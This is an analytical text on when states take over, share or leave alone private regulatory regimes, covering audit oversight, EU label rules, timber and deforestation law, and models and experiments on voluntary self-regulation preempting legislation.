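Congress might have settled for a milder law if the telephone company WorldCom had not admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting in June 2002. A month later, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with only three votes against. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes them, under the SEC's supervision. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants, and its money comes from fees on listed companies and brokers rather than from dues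 that accountants could withhold.

The board is legally a private non-profit, like the brokers' regulator FINRA. It still counts as a state takeover because the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget, and the firms cannot vote on any of them. Some of the profession's own standards remained in force long after self-regulation ended. The board adopted them as a stopgap in 2003 and was still replacing some of them twenty years later.

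There is fairly good evidence that the inspections work. Some countries refused for years to let the board inspect their accounting firms, which created a comparison group. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. Those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, for example. The study compares inspection by the board with no inspection by the board, so it does not show that a public inspector is better than a competent private one.

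The takeover also made audit oversight depend on politics. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to remove board members at will. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted, as part of a budget bill, to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the board later postponed its new rules on quality control for a year. In January 2026 the SEC named a new board chairman, a former partner at one of the large accounting firms, and three new members. It had already cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent. The House bill would still have kept oversight in public hands, and even the board's opponents in Congress did not propose returning it to the profession.

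### Renckens's theory

Scandal explains the timing of the audit takeover, but the EU acted on organic farming without a comparable disaster. Renckens wants to know why it did so, and why it left other popular labels alone. He separates two things a public authority can do:

- **Standards regulation** sets a public definition of the product, and usually a public label or other sign for it.
- **Procedural regulation** sets rules for how private schemes operate, for instance how they choose and accredit auditors.

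*Explaining Public Interventions in Private Governance* (2020), the theory chapter of his book, gives two conditions that make intervention more likely. The first is that a public definition would help domestic producers sell their goods as different from ordinary ones. The second is that private schemes are fragmented in a way that confuses supply chains, weakens the credibility of labels or harms trade. The first condition mainly gives a government reason to write a standard, and the second to regulate procedures. Private schemes also lobby for or against intervention.

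His four EU cases come out as follows.

| Case | Would a public definition help EU producers? | Did policymakers see fragmentation as a problem? | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic food | Yes, it opened new markets for farmers | Yes | Both kinds of regulation in 1991, strengthened in 2007 |
| Biofuels | Yes, it supported farmers and fuel producers | Yes | Both kinds in 2009, more procedural rules in 2015 |
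| Fisheries | Disputed, since most of those involved feared the cost | Yes, until a 2016 report raised doubts | Nothing by late 2017 |
| Fair trade | Hardly, since the EU had few concrete opportunities for producers | No | Decided against acting in 1999 and 2009 |

Organic food and fair trade fit well. Biofuels fit too, though the intervention was milder, because the EU approved private schemes that met its criteria instead of running its own. *Biofuels* (2020) adds that in 2003 the EU had promoted these fuels without intervening in private schemes. It intervened only once the fuels' sustainability was in doubt and the industry needed a public standard to keep its support.

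Fisheries fit the theory less well. It predicts that if fragmentation is a problem and a public label would cost producers too much, the EU will regulate procedures and leave the definition to private schemes. Renckens (2020) reports in *Fisheries* that most of those involved wanted this. But the European Parliament also wanted a full EU label, and a proposal for procedural rules failed in 2008–2009. A second attempt in 2013 was lost in the wider reform of fisheries policy. The two conditions may be better at explaining what governments want than what they pass.

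Fragmentation is also partly a matter of opinion. Fair trade had several competing labels, including Fairtrade International, Rainforest Alliance and UTZ Certified. According to *Fair Trade* (Renckens 2020), policymakers saw the differences between them as commercial and ideological, and lobbying by and for the schemes helped maintain that view. This makes the theory harder to disprove, because the same number of labels can count as healthy competition in one sector and fragmentation in another.

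Renckens used these four cases to develop his theory, so their fit is weak evidence that it would predict new ones. American organic food is a better test, and it fits the theory on both conditions. The state took over American auditing even though neither condition was met. The profession had one set of standards, so there was no fragmentation, and the large accounting firms had nothing to gain from a public inspector. A third condition, a failure that voters notice, seems able to bring about a takeover on its own.

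A more recent EU law supports the point about fragmentation. A 2024 directive, which applies from September 2026, bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme with independent checks. It covers fish and coffee along with other goods. After years of complaints about the number of green labels, the EU has thus introduced procedural rules in the two sectors it had left alone, but it still has not defined sustainable fish or fair coffee.

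### Can states strengthen a private scheme instead?

Government involvement does not necessarily weaken a private standards body. *Dynamic governance interactions* (Gulbrandsen 2014) compared how states responded to forest and fishery certification. The responses differed because states manage forests and fish stocks differently, but in both sectors state involvement strengthened the private scheme.

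In forestry, a government can support certification as a landowner or a buyer. In fisheries, the government sets the quotas and polices the boats, so a Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) assessment is partly an assessment of public officials' work. Some officials resented this, but a certificate can also help a government show that it manages its fish well. In 2012, Western Australia set aside public money to put its fisheries through MSC assessment.

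Gulbrandsen also identifies conditions under which state involvement is likely to weaken a private scheme. The two schemes compared were the leading ones in their sectors, and the result may not hold for weaker ones, because a government has more reason to rely on a scheme that already has expertise and buyers. For well-established schemes, though, the comparison is good evidence that public and private authority can grow without weakening each other.

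### Timber: from sustainability to legality

Governments that wanted to act on deforestation could also leave sustainability to private schemes and legislate only on whether wood was legal. The United States banned trade in illegally logged wood in 2008. In 2010 the EU passed a timber regulation, which applied from March 2013. Both laws required wood to be legal in the country where it grew, but neither required good forest management.

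A legality requirement was easier to defend abroad. Brazil or Indonesia might object to European rules on how to manage its forests, but it had little reason to object to European importers respecting its own laws. But legal wood can come from a badly managed forest, or from one that the owner has a permit to clear.

The EU regulation also required importers to carry out due diligence by collecting information about their wood, assessing the risk that it was illegal and reducing any risk that was more than negligible. *Risk assessment and mitigation*, an article of the detailed EU rules, let importers take a certification scheme into account when assessing and reducing risk if the scheme published requirements covering all the relevant law and a third party made checks, including field visits, at least every 12 months.

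Scholars disagreed about what this would do to private certification. Overdevest and Zeitlin were hopeful, seeing public timber laws, trade agreements and private schemes as parts of one emerging system, in which those running each part could learn from the others and hold them to account. Others expected importers to buy certified wood because it was the easiest way to show they had been careful.

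Bartley (2014), in *Transnational governance and the re‐centered state*, drew on research in Indonesia and China to argue that legality rules could shrink the space for private certification instead of expanding it. A sawmill that can reach the European market with proof of legality has less reason to pay for a stricter certificate.

Bartley thought it would not be entirely bad if legality overtook sustainability certification. His later chapter *Re-centering the State* explains why. Private rules had brought reforms to forests and factories, but these rarely gave more power to the people who lived and worked there. A legality rule, by contrast, makes domestic law matter more.

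Certification has not shrunk so far. FSC had fewer than 30,000 chain-of-custody certificates when Bartley wrote and now has more than twice as many. This growth is evidence against a general decline, but it does not show whether certification has declined in Indonesia and China. The timber regulation may also have been enforced too weakly to test the argument properly.

### The EU deforestation regulation

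The EU has since replaced the timber regulation with a much more ambitious law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), usually known as the EU deforestation regulation. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood. Goods made from these commodities must be produced legally, and they must not come from land deforested since the end of 2020, even if the producing country's law allowed the clearing. Wood must also meet a condition on forest degradation.

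The EU's deforestation regulation reaches people whom forest certification never could, including cattle ranchers. According to the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026), the seven commodities the regulation covers caused about 4.0 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020, and cattle alone accounted for 2.4 million. The regulation affects ranchers only through the beef they sell in Europe, not the beef they sell at home or in China.

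Take a company that imports coffee from Honduras. It has to do roughly the following:

1. It collects the coordinates of every plot where the beans grew, and evidence that the farmers complied with Honduran law.
2. It compares the plots with satellite data, such as the Commission's map of the world's forests in 2020, which has a resolution of 10 metres.
3. It assesses the risk that some of the coffee breaks the rules, and gathers more evidence or changes supplier if that risk is more than negligible.
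4. It files a due diligence statement in an EU database and gives the reference number to customs.

For goods that come entirely from countries the EU classes as low-risk, the importer can skip the third step unless it learns of a problem.

A certificate can serve as evidence in the third of the four steps, but it does not replace any of them. Using a scheme "does not imply a 'green lane'", according to a Commission notice quoted on the International Nut and Dried Fruit Council's *EU* page. The importer is still legally responsible if the certifier was wrong. The European Forest Institute (EFI, 2026) advises firms to record which legal requirements a scheme covers, what its limits are and what else they did to reduce the risk.

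Some private schemes also don't record the information the regulation requires. FSC's credit system, for example, tracks volumes, not the coordinates of the land where the actual wood grew. FSC has added a module for firms that want to use its certificate as evidence under the regulation.

The schemes have asked the authorities to say which evidence counts and when a buyer needs further checks, according to notes from an August 2026 meeting, also published by EFI (2026). At present, one buyer may accept evidence for a plot that another rejects. The campaign group ECOS, however, warns in *Implementing the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) of systemic risks if companies rely on voluntary certification for their due diligence.

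For some time it was unclear whether the law would ever take effect. It entered into force in June 2023, but the EU postponed its application by a year in December 2024 and by another year in December 2025. In May 2026 the European Commission said it would not propose further changes to the basic text. It estimated that its simplifications would cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75 per cent from the original level. Much of the relief went to small farmers and foresters, many of them European, which fits Renckens's view that the interests of domestic producers shape these laws.

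Two measures followed in July. One removed leather and several other products from the law's list and added soluble coffee and some palm oil products from the end of 2027 (Sahai, 2026, *European deforestation regulations and the future of Indian exports*). Removing leather matters because it comes from cattle, the largest cause of the deforestation that the law is meant to reduce.

As of early December 2026, the EU Deforestation Regulation is due to apply from 30 December to large and medium-sized firms, and to smaller ones that the timber regulation already covered. Most other small firms have until 30 June 2027. The penalties far exceed anything a private scheme could impose. Ireland's draft law provides for prison sentences and fines of up to €10 million or 4 per cent of EU turnover, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026).

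States have not taken over forest certification. FSC still writes its own rules, and the EU has written a separate law. The Commission plans to set up a repository of certification schemes relevant to the regulation, which would make the schemes more useful to importers without giving them legal authority. What happens to FSC probably depends on why retailers want its label. If they wanted it mainly as protection against accusations of deforestation, complying with the law now protects them more cheaply, and Bartley's prediction may come true late. If they value what FSC adds on wildlife, workers and local people, they still need the certificate, because a due diligence statement covers those matters only as far as the producing country's law does.

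## Do voluntary rules delay regulation or prepare the way for it?

American accounting firms began reviewing each other's work in 1977, while Congress was investigating the profession. A bill to put auditors under a public regulator failed the following year, and Congress passed no such law until after Enron collapsed, about 25 years later. Peer review may have helped delay it. Organic growers also wrote their own rules, but then asked for a law based on them.

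Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American appliance makers' association, was unusually open in arguing that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote him in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and build a formal model of this strategy, known as preemption by self-regulation.

### How restraint can prevent a campaign

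The model has firms that pollute and citizens who buy the firms' products but dislike the pollution. Events follow in three stages:

1. The firms choose how much to clean up voluntarily, which may be nothing.
2. The citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the lobbying settles how much more the law demands.
3. The firms produce and sell their goods.

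Citizens who campaign for a pollution law face a fixed cost, because they must find out what the pollution does to them, work out which laws would help and agree on a strategy. Firms can organise far more cheaply, since there are few of them and each knows roughly what a law would cost it. Maxwell and colleagues set the firms' organising cost at zero.

Suppose a law would be worth *G* to the citizens, the firms' voluntary effort is already worth *v* to them, and organising costs *f*. They campaign only if

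*G* − *v* > *f*

The smallest effort that prevents a campaign is therefore *G* − *f*. If *G* is 10 and organising costs 6, an effort of 4 is enough. If organising costs only 2, the firms need an effort of 8.

But firms will only put so much effort into avoiding a law. Beyond a certain level, they do better to do nothing and fight the campaign. In this invented example, suppose that level is 7.

| Organising cost | Effort that prevents a campaign | What the firms do |
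|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | Nothing, since nobody would campaign anyway |
| 6 | 4 | Make an effort of 4 |
| 3 | 7 | Make an effort of 7, the most they will accept |
| 2 | 8 | Nothing voluntary; they fight the law instead |

Firms voluntarily restrain themselves more as campaigning gets cheaper, because better-organised citizens are a greater threat. Once citizens are so well organised that placating them would cost more than fighting them, firms abruptly stop restraining themselves at all.

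Each firm would also prefer its competitors to clean up. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting separately can still prevent a campaign if the effort needed is small, because each knows its own share makes the difference. A larger effort requires coordination, for example through a trade association, so they want antitrust law to allow it. This is a practical concern, since the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its largest members under the threat of antitrust investigations.

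### When does society gain?

If organising costs the citizens 6, they are equally well off with 4 units of voluntary effort or with a law worth 10, which leaves them 4 after the cost of getting it. The firms are better off with the voluntary effort, because they do less than a law would have required and nobody spends anything on a political fight.

In the full model, the citizens also end up better off than if they had fought an industry that had done nothing. Each unit of voluntary effort reduces what a later law demands by less than one unit, so a campaign against an industry that has already made an effort ends with a higher total effort. If the total rises by a quarter of a unit for each voluntary unit, campaigning is worth 10 − ¾*v*, and the firms have to make an effort of 5⅓ instead of 4 to prevent it.

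Maxwell and colleagues prove this assuming that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. They compare voluntary effort with the law that lobbying would have produced, not with the best possible law. They show that lobbying produces too little pollution control because each of the many citizens leaves the work to others. Voluntary effort may fall even further short. In the example, the air gets 5⅓ units of cleaning instead of at least 10, and the citizens accept this only because campaigning is expensive.

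According to the paper, government efforts to make campaigning cheaper, for instance by funding consumer advocates, can backfire. If organising costs fall too far, firms give up voluntary effort and fight instead, and both sides may be worse off.

This result depends on voluntary effort being binding. Maxwell and colleagues give the examples of a firm that builds cleaner technology into its plant, or sells an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest. A company pledge isn't binding in this way. If citizens stop pushing for a law because of a pledge, and the company rewrites it a year later, they lose the voluntary effort, still have no law, and have to organise again. Citizens also need to know how much effort firms are really making, and Responsible Care gave them little reliable information about that for more than a decade after it began.

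### Did the threat of law reduce toxic releases?

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in American states from 1987 to 1992. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, which King and Lenox later used to study Responsible Care. Total releases of these chemicals fell by 40 per cent over the period.

To compare states, the authors divided each state's releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that caused most of the releases. They measured the threat of legislation by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per head. Where membership is high, residents probably care about pollution and have already done some of the work of organising. Because pollution may itself affect where environmentalists live, the authors replaced each state's actual membership with a prediction based on factors such as education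 and voting.

States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower emissions per dollar of goods. Emission rates also converged across all the states except Montana, where the authors suggest that organising remained too expensive. A single state is weak evidence for that explanation.

These results support the claim that firms clean up more where they face more environmentalists. They do not show that firms were responding to a threat of law, since a state with many environmentalists probably also has more customers, employees and neighbours who criticise polluters. Investors may have mattered too. Maxwell and colleagues cite Konar and Cohen's finding that companies whose share prices fell most when the data first came out later cut their emissions more than their peers.

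The test also does not show that cleaning up prevented any law. The paper describes the 17 chemicals as unregulated, but Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to list them as hazardous air pollutants and to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write emission limits for the industries that released them. Responsible Care, then a year old, had not prevented the amendment. Firms may have made some of the later reductions to prepare for limits they knew were coming.

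### When activists and regulators respond

Activists can also pressure a company directly. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study boycotts as a war of attrition. A boycott harms both the company and the activists, and each side hopes the other will give in first. The outcome depends on whether a public regulator could step in.

- **Without a regulator**, a boycott makes self-regulation more likely. According to Egorov and Harstad, the possibility of self-regulation is good for activists and bad for the firm, because it gives activists something to hold out for.
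- **With a regulator**, these results reverse. The firm restrains itself to keep the regulator away, while activists start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

Forest certification fits the case without a regulator, since it followed boycotts at a time when no binding forest treaty was in prospect.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) reports that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A regulator that hopes a firm will act on its own has a reason to wait, since writing and enforcing a rule is expensive. Voluntary action can therefore delay regulation even when no firm intends it to, and the harm continues in the meantime. As evidence, the abstract mentions that activism and self-regulation are more common in the United States and public regulation in Europe. This pattern is consistent with the paper's model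 but hardly tests it, because the United States and Europe differ in so many other ways.

Voluntary restraint can also make a regulator stricter. Lyon and Maxwell, two of the three economists behind the preemption model, argued in 2016 that regulators may use their discretion over enforcement to demand more from firms that "signal green" (cited in Dana and Nadler 2019, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*). Suppose an official does not know whether a filter would cost a factory $2 million or $8 million. If the factory installs one voluntarily, the official will suspect that the cost is nearer $2 million and see less reason to grant exemptions. A firm that expects this may hide how cheaply it could clean up.

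The two arguments are compatible because they concern different audiences. A firm's visible effort may satisfy citizens who would otherwise campaign for a new law, while officials who enforce an existing law may take the same effort as evidence that the firm can do more.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The preemption model assumes that people want less regulation once companies have acted. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this assumption on the three groups that demand environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials.

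Their questions about bluefin tuna show how the experiment worked. Respondents first read arguments for and against a ban on selling the fish in the United States, and said whether the government should introduce one. They then imagined that tuna companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in part of the waters where bluefin live, and answered again. The researchers varied two things:

- **Breadth:** either all the companies took part or only half of them.
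- **Depth:** the companies gave up either 40 per cent of the waters (deep) or 20 per cent (shallow).

The other issues were car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, plastic packaging, wind turbines that kill birds, and neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that may harm bees. For cars, the proposed law would have required 60 miles per gallon, and the companies offered 50 or 40.

The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition. The first group of officials had 923 people. Malhotra and colleagues put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges below cover answers on the first, second and third issues each respondent saw.

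| Group | All firms, deep measure | All firms, shallow measure | Half the firms, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

Support for regulation fell sharply when the whole industry took part, even among committed environmentalists, but barely changed when half the industry did.

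In a second survey, of 608 officials, support fell by 4 or 5 points when 75 per cent of firms took part, by 7 to 11 at 95 per cent, and by 12 to 16 at 100 per cent. A few firms staying out can therefore undo much of the effect of the others' participation.

The depth of the measures mattered less. Deep measures had more effect on activists than shallow ones, but the shallow ones still had more than half as much. Among officials the difference was only a few points. The sample of the general public, 1,708 adults interviewed in 2014, also lowered its support when the whole industry acted. In two later experiments with about 2,000 people each, on neonicotinoids and tuna, the public did not distinguish between deep and shallow measures.

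This gives industry a reason to prefer weak institutionalisation. Based on these results, the laxest standard in the ten-firm example would reduce demand for a law more than the strictest one would. Forest certification covers too little of the world's forest to reduce that demand much, but a code as widespread as Responsible Care could reduce it considerably.

The experiments have some weaknesses. Respondents had to assume that companies would keep their word, which is often disputed in real life. Only 9 per cent of the officials invited to the first survey completed it, and 6 per cent of those invited to the second. Most were local officials, who have no say over national fishing bans. Asking people the same question several times might also prompt them to change their answers. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in the two later experiments by asking some participants only once, and the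 results were much the same.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Dana and Nadler found the opposite in two studies, where an announced change in corporate practice could increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political views. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes the research question as whether a company such as McDonald's could change its customers' views on laws by changing its own policy, for instance on eggs from caged hens. The announcement may increase support by making people recognise a problem they had not thought about.

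Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans for *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, using real companies and real publicity material. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for corporate responsibility. They registered their plans publicly before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

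In the first experiment, some participants learned about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. All then gave their views on a law that would make shoppers pay a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They made Coca-Cola look more moral and more credible, but no better at persuading people for or against the law.

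Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to give voluntary action the best chance of changing minds. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have fixed opinions on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect on that topic. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit these chemicals, with an endorsement from Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

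The change seems to have been so small because participants who read about Walmart had two opposing reactions. They thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support for one, but they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry version of the neonicotinoid experiment. They found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check question. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Timing may explain some of the difference. By the 2020s many people had heard companies talk about sustainability, and if participants already assumed that companies were acting, reading another paragraph about it would change little.

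Malhotra and colleagues' findings may differ from Dana and Nadler's partly because the two studies asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require the same practices the companies had adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further, such as a ban on a product whose makers had offered farmers safety training. Both findings could be right if, once companies have acted, people become more willing to require the same of everyone and less willing to demand much more. In that case, voluntary rules would do more to determine how strict legislation is likely to be than to stop it.

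Together, the experiments give only weak support to the idea that voluntary action changes public opinion enough to block a law. The evidence is stronger for activists and officials, whom Kim and colleagues did not test. These groups probably matter more, since few voters have a view on neonicotinoids until a campaigner raises the subject. Voluntary rules can also delay a law in a way that opinion surveys cannot detect. Dana and Nadler describe activists who have turned from legislatures to companies because federal law takes too long to change. A campaigner who spends three years negotiating with a retailer may want a law as much as before, but is not lobbying for one during that time.

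### How private rules prepare the way for law

Private rules can make a law easier to pass by showing that it is feasible. Many face scrubs once contained tiny plastic beads, which washed into rivers. In late 2012 Unilever promised to remove the beads from its products by 2015, and other large manufacturers made similar promises. These promises would have made it difficult for the industry to claim that it needed the beads. Illinois banned them in 2014, and Congress banned them nationally in December 2015. The manufacturers' trade association supported the federal law, which also overrode the differing laws that states had begun to pass.

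A private code can also **make a law easier to write**, as the boiler code did for American states. The same thing happened with eggs. In 2015 McDonald's promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens in the United States and Canada within ten years, and many other food companies followed. In 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. The measure took its space requirement for each hen from guidelines that the egg producers' association had published the year before. Washington State cited the same guidelines in its 2019 law, so neither state had to work out its own requirement.

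The companies may not have started this process. Californians voted to restrict cages in 2008, seven years before the McDonald's promise. The law probably encouraged the promises, which then made a stricter law easier to pass.

Finally, firms that follow a private rule may want to **bind their rivals**. A company that pays for cleaner production loses sales to competitors that do not, and a law that requires it of everyone removes the competitors' advantage. Dana and Nadler cite the economist Vincenzo Denicolò's work on firms that go beyond the law partly to trigger tougher regulation, because the new rules will raise their rivals' costs more than their own. Some AI developers have likewise backed bills that resemble their own commitments.

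In 2016, for example, the German government asked companies to check their foreign suppliers for human rights abuses. Compliance was voluntary, but the government wanted at least half of companies with more than 500 employees to be making adequate checks by 2020. In December 2019 more than 40 companies, including the coffee retailer Tchibo and the chocolate maker Ritter Sport, called for a law that would apply to their competitors too. When the government surveyed companies in 2020, fewer than one in five met its criteria. Parliament passed a law in June 2021, despite opposition from the main employers' associations.

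Some firms with voluntary programmes want a law and others don't, and a single firm's position can vary from place to place. Kim and colleagues note that Coca-Cola has supported bottle deposit laws in some places and opposed them in others.

### Laws that came late or never

In other industries, companies adopted voluntary rules while lawmakers were preparing to act, and no law followed. In 1993 and 1994, American senators held hearings on violent video games and introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. The industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, and the senators dropped the bill. California later banned the sale of violent games to children, in 2005, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2011, partly because the industry's ratings already did much to keep children from buying such games.

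Regulation of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, took longer. After several large losses in 1994, members of Congress proposed restrictions on derivatives that banks and securities firms traded privately. In March 1995 six of the biggest Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their own controls, which the *Wall Street Journal* described as an effort to prevent the restrictions. None of the bills passed. In 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation, and it did not bring them under federal control until 2010, after the financial crisis.

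The bills might well have failed even without the six firms' agreement. A new Republican majority with little interest in financial regulation had taken over Congress two months earlier, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve opposed the restrictions. The link between voluntary rules and the end of legislation is clearer with video games, because the senators had said they would prefer the industry to act and withdrew their bill when it did.

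### Telling delay from preparation

A collection of statutes will contain many cases where voluntary rules prepared the way for regulation and few where they delayed it, because when voluntary rules prevent a law, there is no statute to study. A collection of voluntary programmes without laws will exaggerate delay, because many of those industries would have gone unregulated anyway. A fair test has to start with proposed laws, including those that failed, and compare industries or states with similar public concern but different amounts of voluntary action.

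Within a single case, several kinds of evidence can help.

- **What members do in the legislature.** If firms adopt a code to prevent a law, they should cite the code when they testify against bills. If the code is preparing the way, at least some members should testify in favour, as Tchibo and Ritter Sport did in effect.
- **How the final law compares with the first draft.** A law that copies the private rules and extends them to every firm suggests preparation. If the first draft was much stricter, however, the rules may have helped to weaken it, even though a law passed.
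- **What happens to the rules when the threat passes.** Firms that were only trying to avoid a law have little reason to keep up an expensive programme once the bill is dead. Continued effort suggests another motive, such as demand from customers.
- **How long the law took.** Delay is measurable only against an estimate of when the law would otherwise have passed, and such estimates are usually guesswork.

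Germany's approach avoids some of that guesswork. The government named in advance the share of companies that had to comply and the year it would count them, and the governing parties agreed in 2018 to legislate if too few did. Voluntary action still postponed the law by about four and a half years, but companies could not extend the delay merely by making new promises.

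## Which conditions decide the outcome?

Reactor operators and chemical companies both faced stricter law after a disaster. The operators set up an institute that inspects them closely, while the chemical companies adopted a code that asked little of them. The threat of law therefore cannot decide a private regime's future by itself, and six other conditions may matter too:

- Market leverage: do customers turn away firms that stay outside the regime?
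- Concentration: do a few firms account for most of the industry's output?
- Fragmentation: does the regime have rival private schemes?
- Gain from binding rivals: would members benefit from a law that covered everyone else?
- State expertise: could officials write and check the rules without the industry's help?
- Scandal or accident: did voters blame the industry for a sudden, visible failure?

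The table rates twelve regimes at the time each was taking its lasting form or starting to fall apart. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Regime | Market leverage | Concentration | Rival schemes | Threat of law | Gain from binding rivals | State expertise | Scandal or accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests (FSC), 1990s | Some | Low | Yes | Weak | Small | High | No | Niche survival |
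| Fish (MSC), 2000s | Some | Medium | Yes | Weak | Small | High | No | Niche survival |
| Carbon projects (Gold Standard), 2010s | Some | Low | Yes | Weak | Small | Medium | No | Niche survival, after symbiosis |
| Comics Code, 1980s | Weak | High | No | Weak | Small | Low | No | Decline |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2024 | Weak | High | No | Weak | Small | Medium | No | Decline |
| Chemicals (Responsible Care), 1990 | Weak | High | No | Strong | Small | High | Yes | Weak institutionalisation |
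| Reactors (INPO), 1979 | Weak | High | No | Strong | Small | High | Yes | Hybrid |
| Boilers (ASME), 1911 | Weak | Low | No | Strong | Some | Low | Yes | Hybrid |
| Stockbrokers (now FINRA), 1938 | Weak | Low | No | Strong | Some | Medium | Yes | Hybrid |
| Biofuels in the EU, 2009 | Weak | Low | Yes | Strong | Large | Low | No | Hybrid |
| Organic food, 1990 | Some | Low | Yes | Strong | Large | Medium | US only | State takeover |
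| Company auditing, 2002 | Weak | High | No | Strong | Small | High | Yes | State takeover |

Two conditions, the threat of law and market leverage, are enough to sort eleven of the twelve cases by outcome. In six of the seven cases where the threat of law was strong, a public authority shared the work or took it over. Where the threat was weak, regimes with some market leverage survived in a niche, and regimes without it declined.

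The other conditions help to explain what form public involvement took. Officials who could not write pressure-vessel formulas or inspect fields in Brazil left those jobs to private bodies, which produced hybrids. In the two takeovers, organic farmers, who had many rival schemes and much to gain, asked for public control, while accountants, who had neither, had it forced on them after Enron. Rival schemes alone do not seem to be enough to bring about a takeover, since Renckens found wide concern about them in EU fisheries but no EU label followed.

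### The case that fits worst

Responsible Care is the exception among the seven regimes that faced a strong threat of law. It has the same ratings as reactors and company auditing on all seven conditions, yet the three had different outcomes.

Timing probably explains the auditing case. Three Mile Island and Bhopal helped prompt the nuclear and chemical industries to set up their private regimes, whereas Enron discredited a regime that already existed. Such a failure does not always end a regime, though. INPO survived the discovery of the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, perhaps because nobody was hurt.

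It is harder to explain why the chemical industry did not develop something like INPO. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO had members with local monopolies, only a few dozen chief executives to persuade, and an insurer that could raise premiums after a poor evaluation. Any of these differences might be the reason, but two cases are too few to tell which.

The pattern is also weaker among cases not in the table. In the 1990s, the American bills on video games and derivatives led only to voluntary rules.

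### Why concentration and fragmentation go together

None of the five highly concentrated industries in the table had rival private schemes, while four of the six with low concentration did. *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* (2018) compared forestry, clothing, electronics and chemicals to find out why. The strongest explanation for competing regulators was a combination of low concentration, campaign groups that helped govern the schemes, and strict standards from the first regulator.

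Forestry met all three conditions. Firms that found FSC too strict, or disliked sharing power with environmentalists, had a reason to start their own scheme, and no small group of companies could decide for the whole industry. The chemical industry met none of the conditions. The explanation may also apply to boilers and stockbroking, which had many firms but no rival schemes. Campaigners did not help write the rules in either industry, so firms had less reason to set up an alternative.

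### Should the state step in early?

Scholars who agree on the facts of these cases still draw different lessons from them. Grabs and colleagues sort the research into five approaches, which differ in whether they explain events by people's choices or by the structures around them, and in whether they focus on one moment or on change over time.

An episode from forestry shows how much the approaches differ. The American paper industry's scheme gave control of its rules to an independent board after an outside advisory committee failed to satisfy the market. Grabs and colleagues do not discuss this episode or ask exactly when the state should act, but their account of each approach suggests how its supporters would answer.

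Scholars of **strategic calculation** would say that the industry accepted the board because losing customers would have cost it more. They think the state's role depends on the problem. If firms only need to agree on something, such as the pitch of a screw thread, every firm gains by following the rule and the state can stay out. If each firm gains by leaving the effort to others, members will cheat or quit, so the state should step in early and change the incentives, for instance by buying certified goods or accepting certificates as evidence that imports are legal. Many economists in this group also want public monitoring, because shoppers cannot see how a product was made and careless producers can undercut careful ones.

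Supporters of the **learning and experiment** approach include Bernstein and Cashore, who saw changes like the new board as a sign that industry and its critics had begun to share norms. On this view, nobody knows the best rule at the start, so a government that writes one early may well choose badly. It should instead help schemes compare results and review each other's work. Supporters disagree about how much central control this requires. Sabel and colleagues, writing about factory labour in 2000, wanted national governments and the International Labour Organization to steer the process, with legal penalties for bad behaviour. Overdevest and Zeitlin concluded from forestry that no central decision-maker was necessary.

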